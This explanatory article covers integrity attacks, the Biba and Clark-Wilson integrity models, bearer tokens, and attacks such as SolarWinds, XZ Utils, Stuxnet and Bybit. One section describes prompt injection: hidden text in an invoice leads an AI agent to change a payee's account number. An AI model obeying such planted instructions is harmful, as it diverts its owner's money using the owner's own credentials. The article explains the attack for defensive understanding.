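# Integrity attacks in cybersecurity and why they matter once AI systems handle credentials

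## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability mean, and what is a credential?

An integrity attack is a deliberate, unauthorised change to data, software, messages or account records. Examples include altering the bank details on an invoice, hiding extra code in a software update, and giving an ordinary account an administrator's powers. Other attacks on computers steal information or stop a service from working. Integrity attacks matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies now connect AI systems to mailboxes, customer accounts and payment systems. These systems need passwords or digital keys to do their work, and many such keys let them make changes as well as read information.

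### Three kinds of harm

If a stranger reads a bakery's bank balance of £12,000, this harms confidentiality, which means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. If the stranger changes the figure to £2,000, or sends the bank a forged payment order with the same result, this harms integrity. Data and systems have integrity when only authorised parties change them, and only in authorised ways. A stranger could also flood the bank's website with traffic so that the bakery's owner cannot log in to pay the flour supplier. This harms availability, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026) defines as the assurance that authorised parties can reach and use a system when they require it. How much delay counts as a failure therefore depends on the use. An hour's delay is acceptable for a bakery checking its balance but not for an air traffic controller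 who needs flight data.

Any one of these harms can occur without the others. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pointed out that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. The harms also differ in how long they last. Nobody can make a leaked balance secret again, though the figure is still right. An outage ends when the traffic stops. A false balance stays in use, and the bank keeps calculating interest and overdraft fees from it until someone compares it with another record. Protecting one property can also weaken another. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Security of Computer Applications* (1980), written for US federal agencies, gave the example of spare copies, which help an organisation recover lost or destroyed data but make confidentiality harder to keep.

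The same guidelines sorted sensitive government applications into six groups, including payroll and accounting, air traffic control and military command, and listed the major objectives for each. Integrity is on all six lists, while confidentiality and availability are each on two. The Bureau asked for "rigorous" integrity in fully automated payment systems because people find it harder to review what such a system does and so are less likely to catch its errors before they cause serious harm.

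In 1989 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency reviewed the security plans that a new law had required agencies to write. Gilbert (1990), in *1989 Computer Security and Privacy Plans (CSPP) Review Project*, reports that many of the plans equated sensitive information with private or confidential information and did not fully address integrity or availability. The reviewers, who drew mainly on 1,583 plans from 63 civilian agencies, urged agencies to give these two properties the same weight as confidentiality. Three decades later Pescatore (2021), of the security training organisation SANS, still called integrity the most overlooked of the three. Pescatore was commenting on a breach at the European Medicines Agency, in which hackers altered some of the vaccine documents they had stolen before publishing them. This is one practitioner's impression,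 not a measurement, but it is consistent with what the federal reviewers found.

Data can also go wrong with no attacker involved. The Bureau counted accidental alteration as a loss of integrity, and judged that accidents and errors generally caused more losses than deliberate acts. It also counted mistakes in the source documents. This broader sense of integrity requires data to be correct as well as authorised, and not every author accepts it. Brookings' *What do we mean by security anyway* treats a failure as a security issue only if someone intended it. By that test, the software glitch in one Atlanta computer that grounded more than 600 planes in 2011 was not a security issue, but it would have been if a hacker had caused it. Intent also changes the defence. The Bureau compared the problem to protecting a house, where every window the owner closes keeps out some rain, but locking the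 upstairs windows does little against a burglar while a weaker point downstairs stays open.

### Where the three terms came from

Security specialists call the three properties the CIA triad, after their initials, but the idea is older than the name. Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds of violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Their examples of denial of use included crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. They credited the scheme to security specialists such as James Anderson, who wrote an influential 1972 report for the US Air Force. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which they considered the biggest complication for a computer that many people share.

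Accounts disagree about when the modern terms came together. *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates the triad to 1977 and cites the National Bureau of Standards' *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security*, the proceedings of a workshop held in Miami Beach that March. The workshop had separate sessions on data integrity and program integrity. By June 1980 the Bureau's guidelines used the three words together as a heading, with integrity first. The nickname seems to have come some years later. Saylor Academy's *Timeline of the History of Information Security* finds "CIA Triad" in a 1989 security plan from NASA's Johnson Space Center and says someone may have coined it by 1986. Pescatore, who remembers the idea from around 1978, writes that no one really knows and guesses the early 1990s, which the NASA plan shows is too late for the name at least. Most likely, the idea dates from the early 1970s, the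 three words were together by 1980, and the nickname followed in the later 1980s.

Not everyone thinks three properties are enough. Samonas and Coss (2014), in *The CIA Strikes Back*, describe a split between practitioners, who rely on the triad, and scholars, who doubt that it covers the social side of security. They think a broader reading of the three terms can cover most of what the scholars want to add. A 2001 NIST paper instead listed accountability and assurance as further objectives. Accountability, the ability to trace an action to whoever took it, is especially relevant to credentials, because when an intruder uses someone else's credential, the trail leads to the wrong party.

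### Passwords, sessions and tokens

To protect the bakery's balance, the bank must tell the owner from everyone else and then decide what she may do. Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline to show how authority can differ between staff. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. If a reservation agent logs in correctly and asks for the list, authentication has succeeded, but the system should still refuse because the agent is not authorised to print it.

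A credential is anything that proves to a system who is asking or what they may do. A user name alone is not a credential. The Bureau's guidelines distinguish the identifier, which need not be secret, from the test that shows the user is the person it names. The most familiar test is a password, a secret string of characters, but anyone who learns the string can pass. Many services therefore use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of a different kind, such as a fingerprint or a code from the owner's phone, so that a thief can't get in with the password alone.

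Once the owner has logged in, the bank's server opens a session, a period during which it treats requests from her browser as hers. This saves her from logging in again for every page. The server sends the browser a long random string, and the browser returns that string with each later request until she logs out or the session expires.

Programs need credentials too. Suppose the bakery's bookkeeping program collects transactions through the bank's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program can make of another. The owner could type her bank password into the program, but the program could then do everything that she can. It is better for the program to send her to the bank's login page, where she approves the connection. The bank then issues the program an access token, a string that lets its holder act within set limits, usually for a set time. The token's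 scope is the set of actions it permits, such as only reading transactions, or both reading them and scheduling payments.

An API key serves the same purpose but is cruder. A developer obtains a long string from a service and stores it where the program can find it. Many keys work for months or years, until someone revokes them, and some grant every permission the account has.

Some accounts, called service accounts, belong to programs rather than people. The bank might have one for the job that calculates interest every night. Nobody is available overnight to approve a prompt on a phone, so a service account usually logs in with a stored key or token alone. Service accounts can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The Bureau advised giving each user a unique identity so that an organisation could hold that user responsible for later actions. If five programs share one service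 account, the log will show the account but may not show which program acted.

### Why a copied token works

Most access tokens, session strings and API keys are bearer credentials, meaning that they work for whoever holds them. When a server receives an access token, it checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. It does not check who sent it. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of this idea, the capability, which is an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as "incontestable proof" of the presenter's right to use something. A thief can still steal a digital ticket by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing.

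Multi-factor authentication does little to stop someone from using a stolen token, because it protects the login and the server issues the token after the login succeeds. A thief who copies the token doesn't need to log in or provide a second factor.

Designers accept the risk because bearer tokens are convenient. Many servers can check one quickly, and programs can use one unattended. A stricter design ties the token to a private cryptographic key on the holder's device, and the server requires each request to carry a signature that only this key can produce. A copied token is useless without the key. But the device and the server both have to support this design, and many services still accept plain bearer tokens.

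The alternative is to cancel a stolen token quickly, which requires someone to notice the theft. Even then, revocation can cause a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described for shared files. If an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may severely disrupt their work. Short lifetimes are a compromise. A token that expires in an hour is much less useful to a thief than an API key that nobody has changed for three years.

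### From a stolen token to a changed record

Suppose the bookkeeping program has a token that lets it read transactions and schedule payments. Because of a programming mistake, the program writes the token to a log file that engineers read when something breaks. An intruder gets into the server that stores the logs and copies the token. So far, only confidentiality has been lost, because the intruder has obtained a secret but hasn't changed the bakery's bank records.

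The intruder then sends the bank a request with the token attached and receives the list of scheduled payments, which is a second loss of confidentiality. The next request replaces the flour supplier's account number with the intruder's own on a payment due on Friday. The bank's server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and sufficient for the action, then makes the change and logs it under the bookkeeping program's name. The intruder has not had to break the bank's software or guess a password. The changed account number is a loss of integrity, and the bakery loses the money when the payment goes out on Friday.

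The token's scope determined how much harm the intruder could do. A read-only token would have let the intruder learn the bakery's affairs but not change anything. The NIST paper of 2001, as Saylor Academy summarises it, makes the general point that the security objectives depend on one another. Its example is a superuser's password, which gives access to everything on a machine. If that password leaks, the loss of confidentiality puts integrity at risk.

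Altering data can also lead to unauthorised access, because the records of who may do what are themselves data. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would find out whether a user, O'Hara, could get at a certain file. One must check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change that list, and whether O'Hara can change the rules on who may change it. An intruder who can edit permissions can gain access to everything they protect with one unauthorised change. The Bureau's guidelines put changes to authorisation tables among the most privileged actions on a system, and advised allowing them only from a controlled area, with both visual and automated identity checks.

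### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to its input. A chatbot is a language model used for conversation. A chatbot that is not connected to any other system can give the bakery's owner bad advice about a payment but cannot make the payment.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over several steps. Its owner might ask it to pay this week's invoices. The model produces a request to open the mailbox, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the messages. The model uses these messages to produce its next request, perhaps to the bank. The bank requires a credential, so the agent needs a way to use one, and how it does so varies.

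Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its working material together as text. An attacker places text in something the model will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, one of the bakery's invoices might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to replace the supplier's account number before paying. An employee would not see it, or would find it suspicious, but a model may follow it. The agent would then make the change with the bakery's own valid token, so the attacker would not need to steal a credential.

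## How can integrity be turned into rules that a computer enforces?

When the intruder changed the flour supplier's account number, the bank's server accepted the request because the token was valid. It did not check where the new number came from or whether the change made sense. In 1977 Kenneth Biba wrote rules about the origin of data, and in 1987 David Clark and David Wilson wrote rules about the procedures that change data.

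### Biba's levels

The US military already had rules against leaks. Every person and file had a security level, and a program could not read files above its own level or write to files below it, so secrets could only move upwards. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the US Air Force, explains why these levels cannot also protect integrity. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. But many ordinary programs need to read it, so its security level must be low, and any program at that level may also write to it.

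Biba therefore gave each file a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage of that file could do. Each program also has a level, which depends on how far the organisation trusts its user. What Biba called the strict integrity policy has two main rules:

- No read down: a program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.
- No write up: a program may write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.

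A third rule stops a program from calling on another program above its own level.

The ban on writing up stops untrusted programs from changing trusted records. The ban on reading down deals with indirect attacks. Biba compared a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food. An attacker who cannot write to a ledger may still be able to plant something harmful in a file that the ledger program reads.

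Together the rules guarantee that data never move from a less trusted file to a more trusted one. They reverse the military secrecy rule, which keeps data from moving from a more secret file to a less secret one. Let i(x) be the integrity level of x, and suppose that program P copies data from file A to file B. P has read A, so i(P) ≤ i(A). P has written to B, so i(B) ≤ i(P). Therefore i(B) ≤ i(A), and the same argument applies to every step in a longer chain of copies.

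### How a program loses the right to write

Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy. It lets a program P read any file A, but after each read, P's integrity level becomes min(i(P), i(A)), the lower of the program's level and the file's.

Suppose the bakery's computer has three levels. The ledger is at level 3, the staff's delivery notes are at level 2, and invoices emailed by outsiders are at level 1. The bookkeeping program starts at level 3 and opens one file of each kind.

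| The program reads | Its level afterwards | Files it may still change |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger (3) | min(3, 3) = 3 | Ledger, delivery notes, invoices |
| A delivery note (2) | min(3, 2) = 2 | Delivery notes, invoices |
| An emailed invoice (1) | min(2, 1) = 1 | Invoices only |

If the invoice contains something that hijacks the program, the damage cannot reach the ledger. But reading a legitimate invoice also stops the program from writing to the ledger, so it can't record the invoice it opened. Biba admits in the MITRE report that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can become unable to finish its work just by reading the wrong file, and the only remedy is to restart it.

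The strict policy does not help the bakery either. A bookkeeping program's main purpose is to enter invoices in the ledger, and the policy prevents this at every level. A program at level 3 cannot open the invoice, and a program at level 1 can open it but cannot write to the ledger.

Biba's ring policy drops the ban on reading down and keeps the ban on writing up. The bookkeeping program can then do its job, but it has to check everything it reads. If an outsider gets a harmful invoice past those checks, the program may use its own authority on the outsider's behalf, which programmers call the confused deputy problem. A still weaker version only records how far low-integrity data may have spread, so it can alert an administrator to contamination but cannot prevent it.

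Biba recommended the strict policy because it gave the most practicable protection and was simple enough to enforce reliably. He admitted that some users would find it too cumbersome, and that it did little to prevent accidents, since a mistake in a highly trusted program doesn't break any of the rules. The low-water mark idea still survives in some designs for AI agents, which restrict what an agent may do after it has read untrusted text.

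A more basic limit is that controls on the flow of data can do less for integrity than for confidentiality. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can write bad data without having read any. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the program itself. Biba assumed that someone outside the system had checked each program at the start, and he defined integrity as keeping to a set code of behaviour, whatever the merits of that code.

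### Clark and Wilson's procedures

Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, looked at how businesses had protected their books before computers. In a 1987 paper, they argued that commercial security was mainly about preventing fraud and error, and that bookkeepers already had two good methods for preventing both. Staff changed the accounts only through standard transactions, and no single person handled a transaction from beginning to end.

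Clark and Wilson turned these methods into a model with four main parts:

- A constrained data item is a record that the rules protect, such as an account balance. Other data, such as whatever a customer types into a form, are unconstrained.
- A transformation procedure is an approved program that takes constrained items from one valid state to another. Nothing else may change them.
- An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained items are in a valid state.
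- Separation of duties divides a transaction among several people so that nobody can complete it alone.

Suppose the bakery has £12,000 in its bank account and wants to pay £800 to its flour supplier, which has £3,000 at the same bank. Bank staff handle the payment.

1. The owner's payment form arrives as unconstrained data. A transformation procedure checks that both accounts exist, that the amount is positive and that the bakery can afford it. The procedure then either rejects the form or creates a pending payment, which is a constrained item.
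2. A clerk logs in to prepare the payment. The system authenticates the clerk and consults a list of permitted combinations of person, procedure and records. The list lets this clerk prepare payments but not release them.
3. A second employee, who may release payments but not prepare them, compares the pending payment with the owner's instruction and starts the transfer.
4. Another transformation procedure subtracts £800 from the bakery's balance and adds it to the supplier's. The balances are now £11,200 and £3,800, and their total is £15,000, as before. The procedure also writes an entry in a log that allows additions but no edits.
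5. That night a verification procedure adds up the accounts and compares them with the log.

These rules stop an engineer from changing a figure in the balance file with a text editor, because a text editor is not an approved procedure. Biba's rules would allow the edit if the engineer and the program both had a high enough integrity level. These rules also solve the bakery's invoice problem, because untrusted data can enter the books through a procedure that someone has certified to handle any input safely. Separation of duties limits what an intruder can do with a stolen credential. An intruder with the clerk's password can prepare a false payment but needs a second person, or a second password, to release it.

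The verification step can also include checks outside the computer. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes the model as based on the idea that business records represent something real. Staff can count the stock in the warehouse or the money in the safe and compare it with the records, a test that Biba's levels don't provide.

The weak point of Clark and Wilson's model is certification. The computer enforces four of the model's nine rules, including the rule that only listed people may run listed procedures. The other five require people to certify, for example, that a procedure keeps the accounts valid or that the list separates duties. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, but their judgement can still be wrong. People must also certify a procedure again whenever it changes.

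*A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (Parker, 1995) describes a case that shows what certifiers can miss. A software company under pressure to meet a delivery date supplied an accounts-payable program without the check for duplicate payments. An accountant at the client company noticed the omission and exploited it to embezzle a large sum. A duplicate payment leaves the books balanced, because the money that leaves one account arrives in another, so a verification procedure that only checks totals would not have found the fraud. A certifier would have had to notice that the check was missing from a program that otherwise worked.

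Similarly, a forged change to the supplier's account number can be well formed, come with a valid token and leave every total correct. Only someone who checks the new number with the supplier is likely to catch it.

Clark and Wilson's paper led to a three-day workshop in Massachusetts in October 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop laid a foundation for further progress in defining a model of information integrity. So a decade after Biba, specialists were still working out what such a model should contain.

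### What hashes and signatures prove

Both models depend on a computer that controls every attempt to change a record. Once the bakery emails a file or copies it to a disk, its computer can no longer stop anyone from altering that copy. The recipient can only try to detect the change. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a data integrity service as one that makes changes detectable. In Shirey's view, no system can prevent changes unless it is free of errors and no malicious user has access to it.

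The parity bit is a very simple check, an extra digit that records whether a message contains an odd or even number of 1s. It reveals a change to one bit but misses a change to two. That may be enough to catch errors from a noisy telephone line, but an attacker can easily get around it.

A cryptographic hash is much stronger. It is a short, fixed-length string that a program calculates from a file of any size. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and designers choose the calculation so that finding another file with the same hash would take impractically long. If today's hash of the ledger matches yesterday's, the bakery can be confident that the ledger is the same. The match doesn't show who wrote the ledger or whether its figures are right. The bakery must also keep yesterday's hash safe, because an attacker who can replace both the ledger and the stored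 hash will pass the test.

A digital signature adds evidence of a document's origin. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. To sign a document, the signer's software calculates a hash of it and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since.

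A valid signature made with a private key connects a document to the computer that signed it, but doesn't show that the computer's owner intended to sign. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, explained this in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000). He had signed thousands of electronic documents, and his computer had done the mathematics every time.

Keeping the key on a smart card makes it harder to steal but doesn't close this gap. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA signature method, noted in lecture slides at MIT that a smart card cannot communicate directly with its owner. The owner has to trust the computer's operating system to give the card the right message. Malicious software could show the bakery's owner a payment of £800 to the flour supplier while sending the card a payment of £8,000 to a thief. The card would sign the larger payment, and the bank would find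 the signature valid.

A card reader with its own screen helps if the owner reads the screen. Even then, people sign things that they have misunderstood or that are false. A genuine signed order can also cause harm if someone sends it twice, so banks need a serial number or something similar to recognise the second copy.

### Does integrity include being correct?

Hashes, signatures and Biba's levels all concern whether data have changed and who could have changed them. Authors disagree about whether integrity should mean more than this.

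Parker, who had studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, thought that the triad put too much into three words. He added authenticity, possession and utility to make six properties, now called the Parkerian hexad. To show that each property was necessary, he described a loss that he thought no other property covered. His example for utility was a firm that encrypts its only copy of valuable information and loses the key, so the file is still there but useless. For possession, he described burglars who steal every copy of a company's master files and demand a ransom, perhaps without reading any of them. For authenticity, he described a book distributor who replaces an obscure publisher's name on a disk with a famous one and sells the book abroad. His example for integrity was the missing check for duplicate payments.

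Possession is a useful idea for credentials. Someone who steals an encrypted password file has the passwords in one sense but cannot yet read them. Copying a token ends the owner's exclusive possession of it.

Parker's distinction between integrity and authenticity is harder to apply. He defines integrity as information being whole and sound, and authenticity as its being genuine and conforming to fact. He judged that the relabelled book kept its integrity because the text was complete, even though the distributor had altered the disk without telling either publisher. By the same reasoning, changing the bakery's balance from £12,000 to £2,000 in an otherwise complete ledger would seem to harm authenticity, not integrity, but most specialists would call it a plain integrity attack. Parker lists modification and false data under a joint heading for both properties, so he may also have found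 the two hard to separate.

Shirey more clearly separates three kinds of integrity. Data integrity means that values have not been changed without authority or by accident. Correctness integrity concerns the information the values represent, and source integrity concerns whether their source is trustworthy.

Schneier (2025), in *The Age of Integrity*, prefers one broad term. He acknowledges the narrow sense, protection from tampering, but extends integrity to keeping data correct and accurate from collection to deletion. Honest mistakes therefore count as integrity failures, and the undo button is an integrity measure. He compares this with privacy, where leaving personal data exposed is a breach even if nobody looks at it. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, also include completeness, quality and a trustworthy source, which restores much of what Parker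 had removed from the term.

Several of the integrity failures in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) had no attacker. The paper classifies Facebook's global outage of 2021, which began with one mistaken command, as a failure of input integrity. It classifies the North American blackout of 2003, which affected 55 million people, as a failure of processing integrity because a control-room process had failed to refresh. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Schneier also described the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled Windows machines worldwide in July 2024 as an integrity failure. He added that integrity failures which cause widespread harm are security failures. Under the Brookings test, which requires intent, the CrowdStrike error would not be a security issue.

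Some readers of Schneier's blog objected. In a comment on *The Age of Integrity*, Clive Robinson argued that integrity concerns whether data arrive unchanged, so garbage that nobody alters on the way still has integrity. He thought Schneier's worry about AI was mostly about whether the input is true. A reader called Gert-Jan, commenting on *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, asked what use it is to know that information is unaltered if it came from an unauthenticated source. These are only blog comments, but Shirey's glossary makes the same distinctions. Schneier also has a commercial interest in the subject, as chief of security architecture at Inrupt, which cites his argument in promoting its own approach to personal data for AI assistants.

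The critics are right that unaltered data and true data need different protection. Suppose the bakery's owner mistypes the supplier's account number. She is authorised to enter it and does so in the authorised way, so there is no integrity failure in the narrow sense. The hash of the record will match, and her signature on the payment will be valid. Schneier would call the wrong number an integrity failure, but someone has to check it against the supplier's invoice to find it.

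## What have integrity attacks done, and why are they hard to notice and count?

Unlike an owner who mistypes a supplier's account number, an attacker who changes it has a reason to defeat any check against the invoice, perhaps by changing the invoice too. In six well-documented cases, attackers changed software, factory instruments, bank records or the screens on which people approve payments, and they usually tried to hide the change.

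### Software that differs from its source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Binaries are very hard to read, so someone who wants to know what a program does usually reads the source.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to defeat such a review. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes software misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. It took three steps:

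1. He added code to the compiler that recognised Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it inserted a second password that would open any account.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler translated itself, it put both additions into the new copy.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both additions from the source.

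After that, a reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Yet each new compiler built from the clean source still contained the backdoor and added it to the login program.

Thompson's code for the attack, from 1975, is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. It is included in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post by the programmer Russ Cox on the blog research!rsc. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler, then watched to see if they would find the backdoor. They noticed only that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code. They eventually got back to a clean compiler but, by Thompson's account, never learned what had been wrong. When Cox ran a version without the bug, the altered compiler was 12,918 bytes long and the clean one 10,724, a difference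 that is obvious only to someone who has both files.

A compiler can be tested for a backdoor like Thompson's, so his moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" is a little too pessimistic. David Wheeler developed such a test in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary is clean, the final result should match it bit for bit. The test needs a second compiler without the same backdoor, and someone has to take the trouble to run it.

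Thompson's backdoor was a demonstration, but the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas software company, used a similar method against thousands of customers. Businesses and government agencies use the company's Orion software to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program called Sunspot on the computers that compiled Orion. *SUNSPOT*, a technical report by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, describes how Sunspot searched for MsBuild.exe, the program that runs the compilation. According to SecurityWeek, it searched every second, and when it found an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor called Sunburst. Sunspot restored the original file once the build finished. It also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, according to Cybersecurity Dive, since an error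 might have made a developer look more closely.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders put test code in an October 2019 update to SolarWinds' Orion software, and by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it out as an ordinary update. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because the software did come from SolarWinds.

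SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the backdoor. The intruders sent further tools to only a few hundred of them, and at some victims they also forged login tokens. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack in December 2020 after its staff questioned a second phone registered to an employee's account. SC Media reports that before then, two customers had contacted SolarWinds' support staff about what now look like effects of the attack.

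Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. SolarWinds agreed to pay shareholders $26 million, but that leaves out what its customers spent searching their own networks. It is also unclear how and when the intruders got in. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in 2023 that they used a stolen login to the company's remote-access system in January 2019. The SEC later dropped its case, and Cybersecurity Dive puts the likely date of access at September 2019.

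An attacker may not need to steal anything, as the case of XZ Utils shows. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Collin had willingly given Jia Tan authority to publish new versions.

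Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. Most of the harmful code was in compressed files that looked like test data. The line that unpacked it was only in the release archive that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where other programmers would normally read the source. On some systems, the altered code loaded into the program that handles remote logins, where it would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands without an account on the machine.

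Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. Freund reported to a security mailing list on 29 March that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, but not the stable versions that run most servers. Nobody has found a case of an attacker using it, so its main effect was the work of removing it. The discovery was largely luck, and the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't delayed logins by half a second.

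### Instruments that show normal readings

The Stuxnet program sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread through infected USB sticks and the computers of Iranian contractors, which let it reach machines with no internet connection. Later versions carried digital signatures made with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip makers, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted parts of Stuxnet as genuine drivers. It also used a password that Siemens had built into its industrial software.

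Stuxnet targeted the small industrial computers that control the centrifuges. Engineers at the security firm Symantec took the program apart and found that it changed the frequency of the motors. It raised the frequency from the normal level of about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited almost four weeks, and then cut it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Such changes strain the rotors but can look like a series of ordinary mechanical failures.

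Stuxnet hid its sabotage in two ways. When an engineer used the Siemens software to inspect a controller's program, Stuxnet returned the original code. According to the industrial security specialist Ralph Langner, an older part of Stuxnet, which attacked the valves, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them during the sabotage. Banerjee, a researcher on AI integrity, writes that the operators saw normal readings while the machines were breaking.

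A small antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after a customer in Iran complained that a computer kept restarting. Symantec's earliest sample of the version that changed motor speeds dates from a year earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran never published a figure, although its president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

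### Payment orders and the records of them

In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders totaling $951 million in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks exchange such orders through a messaging network called SWIFT. A 2018 FBI complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, traces the intrusion to emails that a supposed job applicant sent to bank employees in early 2015. The thieves moved through the bank's network to the computers connected to SWIFT. They created the orders with the SWIFT operators' credentials, so the New York Fed could not have recognized them as false from their authentication.

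The thieves also had to change the bank's own records, which would otherwise show orders that no employee had sent. Analysts at the defence company BAE Systems found malware written for this purpose. It changed two bytes in the bank's SWIFT software, which made the program ignore the result of a security check and gave the malware access to the message database. The malware could then delete the thieves' orders and alter the recorded balance. The system also printed each confirmation, so the malware tampered with the confirmations before they reached the printer.

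On Friday 5 February, staff found that the printer wasn't working and assumed it was an ordinary fault. When they fixed it the next day, it printed questions about the orders from the Federal Reserve in New York. By then the Federal Reserve had closed for the weekend, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the stolen money had gone.

The New York Fed had held back 30 of the orders. According to Reuters, one reason was that the word "Jupiter", from the address of a bank branch in Manila, matched the name of a company under sanctions. The other five, worth $101 million, went through. A bank handling one of them questioned a misspelling of "foundation", and that $20 million came back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and much of it disappeared into casinos. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million that year.

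### A screen that shows a different transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required several people's signatures, an example of the separation of duties that Clark and Wilson recommended. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but it replaced the program that controlled the original wallet. The thieves then emptied that wallet of about $1.5 billion, the largest known cryptocurrency theft at the time.

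The signers had prepared the transfer on a website run by another company, Safe. According to Safe's account of the investigation, the thieves infected a developer's laptop on 4 February and took the session tokens for Safe's cloud storage, which got them past multi-factor authentication. On 19 February they changed the code of Safe's website so that it behaved differently only for the wallets they had chosen. The page showed Bybit's signers the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the devices that held their keys. Those devices displayed it only as hard-to-interpret technical data. Having several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same altered page.

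Two minutes after the theft, the thieves put Safe's original code back. But a public web archive had saved copies of the site from before and after the change, and the signers' browsers had kept the altered code in their temporary files. The security firms Sygnia and Verichains used these copies to work out what had happened. Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to North Korea.

Credentials or trusted accounts played a part in all six cases, though they weren't always how the attackers first got in. At Bangladesh Bank and Safe, the thieves first got malware onto an employee's computer, then collected the credentials they needed.

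| Case | Credential or trusted account | Time from the change to its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Code from a trusted colleague | Unknown |
| SolarWinds | Stolen remote login, as the SEC alleged | About ten months |
| XZ Utils | Maintainer's account, willingly granted | 34 days |
| Stuxnet | Stolen signing keys | A year or more |
| Bangladesh Bank | SWIFT operators' credentials | About two days |
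| Bybit | Stolen session tokens | Two days |

The two thefts of money were discovered far sooner than the sabotage and the spying. At Bybit, no one noticed the altered website until the money was gone, but the exchange then discovered the theft within hours.

### What the statistics count

Six famous cases are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, one of the largest collections of incidents, found harm to integrity in 64% of 31,850 incidents, to confidentiality in 82%, and to availability in 53%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one incident can harm all three.

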